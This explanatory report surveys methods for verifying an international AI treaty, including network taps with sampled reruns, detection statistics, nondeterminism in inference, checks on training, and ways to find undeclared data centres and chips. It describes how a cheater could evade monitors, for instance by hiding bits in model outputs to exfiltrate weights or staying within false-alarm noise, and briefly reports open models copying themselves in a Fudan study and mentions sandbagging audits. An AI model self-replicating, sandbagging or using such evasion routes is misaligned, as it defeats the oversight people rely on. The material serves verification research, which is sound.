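A data centre's network traffic can serve as a record of what its machines did, because every prompt, instruction and data file reaches the chips over a cable and every answer leaves over one. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases a verification system on this traffic in the June 2026 working paper. The system records the traffic as fingerprints, and computers inside the building repeat a random sample of the work to check whether they get the same result.

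Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government colluding with all its companies, and the verifier is a similar alliance that would steal the prover's models if it could. The hardest violation to catch is the use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. A system that could catch this could also catch a forbidden model or a secret training run, because their traffic would not match the declared work.

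### Following one request

Suppose a customer in Shanghai asks a Chinese model to check some code, and the United States is the verifier. The request passes through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The tap sits on the only link between the outside world and a sealed-off group of chips. The group can be as small as a few hundred chips if they only run models. The tap calculates a fingerprint for each small batch of traffic without interpreting its contents. Its circuits are fixed, so nobody can reprogram it. Both governments receive the fingerprints and record when they arrive.

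China keeps the original traffic, or enough information to recreate it exactly. It also writes a manifest, in which it might state that a certain sequence of fingerprints contains the answer to a certain request. The United States can use the manifest to choose samples without trusting it, because later checks would expose a false entry.

Weeks later, the Americans happen to pick this request for checking. They send their choice into the data centre over a one-way link, and China delivers the originals to a sealed room in the same building, along with the technical details needed to repeat the work. The room holds at least three small clusters of computers: one that China trusts, one that the United States trusts and one from a third party. Each cluster recalculates the fingerprints, reassembles the request and the answer, and runs the declared model again. It then checks the work against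 the rules, for instance by looking up the model on an approved list.

A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree. If they disagree, the two states investigate. If the clusters find nothing wrong, the result may be just a list of the fingerprints they checked. If China can't produce an original that matches its fingerprint, it has failed the check outright. A rerun that gives a different answer from the recorded one is harder to interpret, because the cause may be a technical error.

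The verifier can also recheck old records with better software. A cheater would therefore have to hide its work from future checks as well as current ones, for as long as the agreement required it to keep the originals.

### Comparing computers that neither side shares

Scher and Thiergart expected reruns to need a data centre that all the parties trusted, which they called "a tall order". Cankaya's clusters remove that need by checking each other. If a Chinese cluster falsely approved a forbidden job, its result wouldn't match the American cluster's. If an outgoing message from the American cluster contained Chinese secrets, Chinese equipment would detect that the message didn't match China's own result. The protection fails if one state can exploit the same flaw in every cluster, so Cankaya wants the clusters to have different suppliers, hardware and software.

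Even a state's own cluster may need AI chips that are too complicated to check. Cankaya pairs each chip with a much simpler computer, which passes on the inputs but withholds the answer that the prover recorded. A sabotaged chip therefore can't just return the recorded answer.

The taps need a further precaution because network traffic includes some numbers that must be random for security, and whoever chooses them could use them to carry a hidden message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each state commit to a number before either reveals its own. The device then combines the two, so neither state controls the result.

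The sealed room needs stricter protection than the rest of the data centre because the verifier's machines there handle model weights and customers' data, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. A prover gains very little by smuggling a few bits out of its own servers. The sealed room may hold only three racks of equipment, which makes it easier to guard.

### How many samples to check

The formula for inspecting machines at random also applies to recorded work. If a share *f* of the work breaks the rule, each random sample misses the violation with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that *n* independent samples catch at least one violation is

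*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*

Cankaya gives these values:

| Samples checked | Chance of detection if 1% of the work is in breach | Chance of detection if 0.1% is in breach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

For a 95 per cent chance, *n* must be about 3/*f*. The total amount of work doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample, so the checks take little compute. Cankaya assumes that 200,000 chips would handle about 17 billion requests a day, and 3,000 samples work as well there as in a data centre a thousandth of the size.

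However, 0.1 per cent of 17 billion is 17 million requests a day, enough for a large cyber campaign. The two states would have to decide how many forbidden requests a day would be dangerous and calculate *f* from that. To detect a violation of 1.7 million requests a day, they would set *f* at 0.01 per cent and need about 30,000 samples. They could spread the checks over time if they expected violations to last. Checking 300 samples a day gives only a 26 per cent chance of catching a 0.1 per cent violation on the first day, but a 95 per cent chance within ten days.

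Sampling also makes slow zero-knowledge proofs more practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips working at zkLLM's speed could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the work was in breach. Those chips would make up 0.05 per cent of a 200,000-chip fleet, but the calculation assumes a model with 13 billion parameters, and larger models would need more chips. Proofs could make the sealed room unnecessary, but most current proof systems reveal the model's design, and nobody has yet reproduced an AI chip's exact rounding inside a proof.

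A good chance of detection deters a state only if getting caught is costly enough. Cankaya takes the condition from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell:

*P* × *C* > *G*

Here *C* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the expected gain from cheating. The cost has to be only slightly larger than the gain if *P* is 95 per cent, but almost four times as large if *P* is 26 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities well for a superpower, and a state that expected a decisive military lead might accept any plausible penalty. The penalty also has to arrive before the state has secured its gain.

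### Work that leaves no record

The formula covers only recorded work, so it doesn't apply to undeclared data centres or to work inside a declared one that no tap records. Taps on the outside links are meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out, but they don't stop the chips from doing that work.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much information could leave unnoticed in small variations in a model's answers, if the reruns tolerated some mismatch. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and 0.1 hidden bits per token, the total is

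200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a prover could get a one-terabyte model out in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the prover controls every answer. But accepting a rerun that only roughly matches still leaves a serious gap.

Information could also leave by radio or through power cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, and estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 per cent of the price of the cluster. Cankaya suggests checking for hidden work on the chips themselves by filling their memory with random data and then asking for random pieces of it back, with a deadline too short for a machine to fetch the data from elsewhere. Filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes,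 during which the chips could do no other work.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An honest prover can fail a rerun because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant figures. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

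AI chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can slightly change the rounded total. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together. A tiny difference can change the next word the model picks, and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same model ran the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always picked its highest-scoring word.

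Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to tell harmless differences from a changed model. A model gives every possible next token a score, and usually adds random noise before choosing the highest total. If the prover and the verifier generate the noise from the same starting number, they both get the same noise. For each token, the verifier calculates

*δ* = *s*(*v*) − *s*(*p*)

where *v* is the token that the verifier's rerun would choose, *p* is the token that the prover reported, and *s* is the score including noise. When the two tokens match, which happened more than 98 per cent of the time, *δ* is zero. Rounding usually changes the choice only when two tokens are almost tied, so it produces small values. A different model produces large values more often. The verifier averages *δ* over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold based on honest runs.

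With 300 tokens, this method could distinguish a model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly. A second method, which compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal activity, needed only two tokens. But it can't show that the model generated the text, because a prover could write any text and then record the model's activity as the model processed it.

Small changes are harder to detect when a treaty allows more types of chip, because the verifier has to tolerate more variation. For one of the two models in a test with mixed hardware, differences between two types of Nvidia chip partly hid a small change in how randomly the model chose its words.

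Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that reruns can match exactly. Common software for running models gave identical results on Nvidia chips whenever the conditions were the same. The exception was some software for compressed models, which lets parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. To make an exact rerun possible, the prover has to record:

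- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. It reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly in one part of a model with 4 billion parameters. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day would take about three processors, or at least 30 when the extra work of imitation is included.

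In that estimate, the 3,200 requests come from 50 groups of 64. If the prover confined its violations to whole groups, checking 50 groups would catch violations in 0.1 per cent of requests only about 5 per cent of the time, not the 96 per cent Cankaya gives for 3,200 independent samples. The verifier could avoid this by drawing each request from a different group. Cankaya found that a request's result could depend on how many others the chip processed with it, but not on what they contained.

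A model's results can depend on how many requests are processed together. This can expose hidden work, because secret requests running alongside the declared ones would often change the declared results. But the Chinese company DeepSeek has written software for its V4 model whose results don't depend on the size of the group. This makes reruns simpler but removes that way of detecting hidden work, so a treaty might have to require software that keeps the dependence.

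Whole-number arithmetic would avoid the rounding problem because the order of addition wouldn't affect the result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on an ordinary processor and a graphics chip. But the prover would have to convert its models. The published speed gains are also measured against a slow version of the same system, so they don't show how fast it is compared with standard AI software.

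### Why training is harder to check

Answers to customers take up very little network capacity. Cankaya calculates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a group of 256 chips serving a model sends less than one gigabit per second to the outside world, which a cheap network card could handle. Taps on a data centre's outside links would cost about 0.01 per cent of the price of the whole site.

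During training, chips constantly exchange weight updates, and very little of that traffic has to leave the building. Cankaya estimates that taps on the optical links between chips would add 0.2 to 1.5 per cent to the cost and could record only random samples. Much of the traffic inside a rack runs over copper, which is harder for inspectors to split than optical fibre. Baker and colleagues consider taps on individual chips very difficult, and taps between servers more practical but less revealing. Some of Google's clusters connect more than 9,000 chips so closely that an entire training run could take place inside one cluster, without any of its traffic crossing a tap between clusters.

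Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier repeats short segments. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer regularly saves the state of the model and commits to the saved states. Only afterwards does a random draw determine which segments to check. The checker loads the state at the start of a segment, repeats the training steps on the declared data and calculates

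error = (distance from the rerun's final weights to the recorded ones) / (distance the recorded weights moved during the segment)

If the developer reported a segment honestly, the error is close to zero apart from rounding. The error is larger if the developer used data other than what it declared or never did the training.

*OVIG* (2026) also divides training into segments, and notes that shorter segments allow more precise checks but require more evidence. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the developer saves the model every 100 steps, making 1,000 segments. If each saved state takes up 10 terabytes, the developer has to keep about 10 petabytes. If one segment is false, checking 300 of them has a 30 per cent chance of finding it and takes 30 per cent as much computation as the original run. Sampling that takes little computation works for billions of short requests, but not for a few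 hundred large pieces of training.

A treaty could instead make some chips unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can flow in and out of groups of, say, 128 chips, which would allow a model's answers through but not the updates that training requires. Better methods of training across separate groups could make this limit less effective. Cankaya suggests starting with checks on running models and relying on audits of finished models until the checks on training are ready.

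### Deciding whether a mismatch is a fault or a breach

When a rerun doesn't match the recorded result, the verifier can't tell why from the mismatch alone. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, an engineer may have recorded the wrong software version, or the state may have cheated. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If the verifier readily accepts mismatches as malfunctions, cheating becomes safer, but if it treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will destroy the agreement.

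A prover could blame some missing or incomplete records on hardware failures, which are common in large data centres. Based on the failure rate Meta reported when training its Llama 3 models, Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips.

Suppose one honest record in 10,000 fails its rerun for an innocent reason. With 3,000 samples a day, the verifier would get about 110 false alarms a year. If the prover also falsified one record in 10,000, the total would rise to about 220 alarms, and about half of them would be false. The verifier might notice the increase, but only if it already knew the normal rate of faults.

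In the online discussion of Cankaya's paper, one reader argued that a cheating prover could stay within this background noise until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms. That would weaken deterrence, since a prover that can pass off a detected violation as a fault faces no penalty. The problem is worse when AI programs judge what a model was used for, because they have to interpret the model's answers. Checking whether a model is on an approved list leaves much less room for dispute.

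Cankaya wants the two states to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it. They would also agree on a series of steps for investigating a mismatch, each disclosing more information, until they could attribute it to error or malice. The paper doesn't specify those steps. One useful step might be to look for patterns in which work is affected. A failing chip should spoil whatever work it receives, while deliberate false records are more likely to concern particular models or customers.

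### What engineers have built

Nobody has built Cankaya's complete system, but several of its parts have precedents. The German stock exchange uses dozens of devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic. These devices have to produce reliable evidence even when traders have a motive to hide what they did, but they don't have to withstand a foreign government with access to the building. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a more secure tap, but so far it has only run as a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. They expect a hardware demonstration to take a small team a few months.

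The methods for comparing reruns are further along. Karvonen and colleagues have published working code for their method, and Cankaya's exact imitation works for one small model. Cankaya expects the program to extend to the different design that most leading models use, which activates only part of the network for each token, but has not demonstrated this. All the tests used Nvidia chips, so reruns of work on Huawei's chips would need new measurements of how those chips round numbers.

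Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on tap design, traffic fingerprints and memory wiping, and is investigating whether passive splitters will work on the fastest optical links. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with Nvidia H100 servers. A government-funded team there tries to defeat verification methods, controls the test plan and publishes negative findings. These projects can show whether the mechanisms work on real machines, but a rack or a small test site won't reproduce the traffic and faults of 200,000 chips.

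Cankaya's estimated costs are within the limit of 10 per cent of the monitored hardware's cost, but they may exceed the preferred 1 per cent. Taps on the links between chips could cost up to 1.5 per cent and those on storage links up to 0.5 per cent. With defences against radio and other leaks, the total could reach 3 per cent, or roughly $280 million for a data centre like xAI's Colossus 1, which cost an estimated $9.3 billion. This total excludes guards, inspectors and the sealed room. Engineers are also scarce. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people met in Berkeley to plan this work and found the field short of talent and money.

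The burden on honest developers could be a larger obstacle than the equipment. The reader who warned about background noise also objected that exact reruns would force developers to freeze or constantly recheck all their software, which would push serious work onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that the usual software for running models already gives repeatable results. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them. If monitoring made training much slower, even a state with nothing dangerous to hide would have a reason to leave some of its chips undeclared.

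## Undeclared models and data centres

Evaluations, audits and attestation all start from something a state has declared. A state could pass all of these checks and still train a forbidden model in an undeclared building. To find that building, its rival would have to look for physical traces, missing chips or people who know about it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gave an early list of ten methods. Five need little or no permission from the suspected state: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two are location tracking and automatic reporting of forbidden uses, both built into the chips. The paper gave at least one way to evade each method, but didn't estimate how small a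 facility would have to be to escape each one. Later research has tried to estimate this, usually measuring a facility by the number of Nvidia H100 chips it could hold.

### Buildings, heat and power lines

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment often reveals a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 H100s. Such a facility could fit into 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers of a kind found on only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,000 square metres. A facility with 1,000 chips, however, can use the same coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

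The 10 MW figure comes from a single image-recognition program. It found every data centre above that size in its sample, and the four it missed used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. But nobody had tried to hide the data centres in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state did try, its rival couldn't rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

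Wasil and colleagues had high hopes for infrared images, but suggested that a cheat might pump its heat into a large body of water. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined an extreme version of this, with 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The water passing over the site warms by about

Δ*T* = *P* / (*c* × *v* × *w* × *d*)

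where *P* is the heat released, *c* is the energy needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree (about 4 million joules), *v* is the speed of the current, *w* is the width of the site and *d* is the depth of water that the heat mixes into. With 200 MW of heat, a width of 100 metres, a mixing depth of 10 metres and a current of 0.17 metres per second, the water warms by 0.3°C. That is within the natural variation of the sea surface, and most open coasts have faster currents, so a thermal satellite would probably see nothing.

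Satellites would have a better chance of spotting the construction work. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay large enough power cables. Large training runs also need frequent repairs by hand. One of Meta's, on 16,384 chips, was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours. For these reasons, Teague and colleagues expect a cheat to prefer a mine or an ordinary-looking factory, where lorries can deliver equipment without attracting attention.

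Power supplies can also reveal a large site. Scher and Thiergart put the consumption of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Overhead lines of that capacity show up even in public satellite images, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers it unlikely that any large data centre currently runs on buried ones. Utility records can also show a load that hardly changes between day and night, which is another sign of a data centre. At 10 MW, however, the same pattern could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and the utility belongs to the country under suspicion. A state could also avoid the grid. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, which is enough for 100,000 H100s.

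### Counting the chips

A verifier can also start from the factories and trace where all the chips went. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is concentrated enough for inspectors to follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. If inspectors couldn't do this, governments could halt production.

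Chips that companies bought before the agreement are harder to account for. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

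The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. According to *Introducing Plan A*, which describes the group's proposal for a US-China deal, the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips if they worked together. The remaining 1.5 per cent of Epoch's total would still be about 300,000 chips.

Both estimates assume that the records are honest. In written testimony to the House science committee, the analyst Gregory Allen cited reporting on smugglers who learned of an inspection after sending servers with Nvidia chips to China. They copied the servers' serial numbers onto other machines. An inspector should therefore make each chip sign a message with its own key rather than rely on the label.

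American sales records also leave out chips that China makes for itself. IFP, an American think tank, put China's output at 1 to 4 per cent of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. But if American production were equivalent to ten million H100s a year, 1 per cent would be 100,000. The United States would need to inspect Chinese factories, where it could estimate maximum output from the floor area and the number of chip-printing machines. China would want similar access to the records of Nvidia and TSMC.

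### Inspectors and people who talk

Satellite images or missing chips may lead a verifier to suspect a particular warehouse, but someone has to go inside to confirm it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the inspected state can't refuse. No member has ever used this right. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes similar inspections for AI, with warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. An inspector can recognise a room with 100 chips, which a satellite can't, but someone must first work out which room to search.

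Whistleblowers can tell the verifier where to look, and can report a forbidden model as well as a hidden data centre. Their chance of exposing a project depends on how many people know about it. If each of 500 employees had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. With 50 employees, it would be about 40 per cent. The true figures could be much lower, because a government would choose people it trusted, watch their communications and threaten their families.

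The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty might have no fines to share, but Scher suggests other countries could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with employees, because a state could stop them from contacting a foreign inspector. Scher suggests the employee's government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the government's secrets, but few people would accuse their government in front of its officials.

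Intelligence agencies can look for signs of a secret project in unusual hiring, payments and communications. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are able to advance leading AI systems, which is few enough that agencies could feasibly watch for some of them disappearing from public work. Watching researchers will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project will then need fewer people.

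### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues turned methods like these into a six-layer scheme. Each layer alone is meant to let the verifier answer all four of its questions, including whether anything is undeclared.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run | A state may not trust the supplier, and old chips may need replacing | Some versions are common, but a state could probably defeat them |
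| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research and testing |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices check whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Small violations fit within the margin of error | Needs research, sensors and secure computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | A project may have few staff, all of them loyal | Ready to set up |
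| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Other states can't easily check the findings | Already in use for other treaties |

A cheating state can exploit the question that the verifier is worst at answering, but it must still evade every layer of verification that addresses that question. If three independent layers each have a 40 per cent chance of detecting a hidden data centre, the chance that at least one detects it is 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³). If all three fail for the same reason, the chance stays at 40 per cent. A small, loyal staff makes whistleblowers, interviews and spies all less likely to reveal the site. The hardware layers are useful partly because they fail for different reasons.

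The hardware layers are little help in finding undeclared chips. Inspectors can check that the chips on a list haven't moved to a secret site, but this doesn't reveal chips that were never on the list. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around all three hardware layers until research makes substantial progress.

Power monitoring still leaves room for substantial hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much work declared chips could do that power readings would not reveal. In its main case, the limit was 1.16 times the highest rate of declared work. It can exceed 1 because calculations with shorter numbers use less energy and run faster. The limit fell to 0.66 if the verifier could assume that the hidden work used 16-bit numbers, as secret training of a leading model probably would. Rerunning declared work reduced the original figure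 to 0.34, and the tightest arrangement reduced it to about 0.07, equivalent to 14,000 chips in a 200,000-chip data centre.

The example rule forbids any use of a large model, even internally, before it has passed its tests. Suppose an American company trains a large model openly and gives an untested copy to the army, which runs it on 200 chips in an undeclared room. Baker and colleagues would not expect whistleblowers, interviews or spies to be reliable here, because so few people need to know. Power meters in declared data centres would show nothing unusual. Chip security or network taps might prevent the violation by keeping the weights encrypted so that only monitored chips could decrypt them, which would make the copy useless in the undeclared room. Both layers still need research.

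To train its own large model in secret, the army would need thousands of chips for months and many more people. The verification layers that are ready today would be much more likely to detect this, so a treaty signed soon could enforce the rule more convincingly against secret training than against secret use.

### How much hidden computing would matter

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second with 16-bit numbers. If a hidden site achieves 40 per cent of that speed, a typical rate for training, the amount of training it can do in 90 days is roughly:

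| H100s | Power | Visible signs | Calculations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Large power lines and cooling plant | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Unusually large cooling plant for the building | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1–1.3 MW | Coolers like those of a hospital | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1–0.13 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 3 × 10²³ |

Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ calculations. A site with 10,000 chips, around the smallest that satellites reliably find, could do that many in a month. Whether that would break a treaty depends on what the treaty forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training above a fixed number of calculations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A thousand hidden chips could exceed the strictest limit in about a month, while 100,000 would need more than nine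 months to exceed the loosest. If one state somehow collected all 300,000 chips missing from the AI Futures Project's estimate, and each was as good as an H100, it could exceed the loosest limit in about three months.

Hidden chips can also run a model that the state already has. At 13 chips per copy of a trillion-weight model, 1,000 chips could hold about 75 copies. Research can require even fewer chips. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of the techniques with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100s. No known detection method could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would still need a bigger site to find out which were worth using.

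### Cheaper training and scattered sites

Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. If this halved every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in three years and about 6,000 in four, fewer than satellites can reliably detect. New chips would make hiding easier still because they do more work per watt. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. Together, the two trends would cut the site's power consumption from 130 MW to about 4 MW in three years. If inspectors kept new chips out of secret sites, however, a cheat would have to rely on old ones, which would gradually fail.

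Baker and colleagues don't expect any fixed limit to last indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most capable systems, so governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

A state could also divide its training between sites. Satellites could find a site with 10,000 chips, but could not reliably identify ten buildings with 1,000 each. Training across sites is usually inconvenient because it requires so much communication, but new methods are reducing the amount. Baker and colleagues therefore count all the chips under one organisation's control as a single cluster, wherever they are. Chip records would still show 10,000 missing chips, and ten sites would need more staff and deliveries than one. Scher suggests that a treaty might ban research into training across scattered sites because it would undermine verification. That ban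 would be hard to verify, since researchers can do much of the work on a few chips.

### Chips rented in a third country

Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule also covers other countries under American arms embargoes, but it exempts the systems that choose what online shops and social media show their users.

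Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. On that wording, a Chinese developer could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

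A threshold of 760 chips is far too low for satellites to police, so the rule depends on data centres and exporters investigating their customers. The US government should learn more from licence applications about what Chinese companies rent, but the Chinese government gets no matching information about American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around export controls, not as a step towards mutual verification.

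A treaty would also have to settle who declares rented chips. Suppose a Singaporean company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. Malaysia can admit inspectors, the owner knows which chips are there, and the developer knows what they are used for. If each government assumes that another will declare the site, it may go undeclared. A treaty could borrow from the American rule and assign the chips to the country where the user has its headquarters. China and the United States would then each declare the chips their companies rent abroad.

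That wouldn't stop a developer from renting through a front company. Baker and colleagues would require both the owners and the users of large amounts of computing power to make declarations, so an entry missing from one list might appear on the other. They also want every country that hosts such computing to take part, and suggest using export controls to keep chips in countries that do. If Malaysia stayed out, the United States and China would have declarations from the owner and the developer, but no right to inspect the data centre.

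## Research communities and publication venues in China and the West

Before two states can rely on a tool to check each other, engineers in both must build it, try to break it and agree on how to run it. The United States and China each have people who could do parts of this work. But those who know how to test a model mostly lack the authority to make a developer submit one, and the officials who have that authority mostly lack the expertise to test it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the planned talks between the two governments, calls this the expertise-authority gap and finds it in both capitals.

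### Testers and researchers in the West

CAISI has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the US government. It issued at least six assessments of Chinese models between 2025 and September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it test their models, but these arrangements are voluntary, and CAISI can't stop a release.

CAISI's position in Washington is also unsteady. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so the pause was either short or didn't apply to Chinese models.

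Some American expertise is secret. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. An agreement about weapons would require this knowledge, but the people who have it could tell Chinese colleagues very little. The executive order makes cyber testing more secret too, because the benchmark for deciding which models need a government review is classified.

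Britain's AI Security Institute covers more of the technical topics. It runs cyber tests with CAISI, its American counterpart, and has also worked on sandbagging audits and sealed tests. Beijing might find it easier to accept than CAISI, which has a mandate to secure US dominance, although the two work closely together.

Companies such as Anthropic and Google do much of the work on interpretability and sealed testing because they have the weights of the strongest models. Neither company could credibly run the checks under a treaty that covered its own models, but both could build tools for others to run.

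Far fewer people work on verification itself. The main groups are at Oxford, RAND, the Safe AI Forum and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Cankaya wrote or co-wrote at least three papers on the subject in 2026.

These groups overlap. The paper by Bucknall and colleagues has authors from Oxford, RAND and the Safe AI Forum, and one of its two lead authors belongs to both Oxford and the Forum. Ideas spread quickly in a field this small, but few outsiders check it for mistakes. The Bucknall paper is about cooperation between rivals, yet none of its 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. The Safe AI Forum's paper of November 2026 did have authors from both countries.

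### Chinese institutions

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit, is a network of existing institutions and doesn't test models itself, although it sounds like a counterpart to the British and American institutes. Its members include a governance institute at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a think tank with close government ties. According to Asia Society, several of them do test models.

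The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably China's closest technical counterpart to CAISI. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. The laboratory then applied the framework to Chinese and Western models in a technical report. It tested whether they could help with cyber attacks and biological weapons, deceive people or self-replicate. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and no model reached red. Like a treaty test, the exercise measured models against thresholds, but the laboratory chose the thresholds itself and developers faced no penalty for crossing them.

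Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two open models could make working copies of themselves when given suitable tools. Meta's model succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. Because both models are open, American researchers could repeat the experiment.

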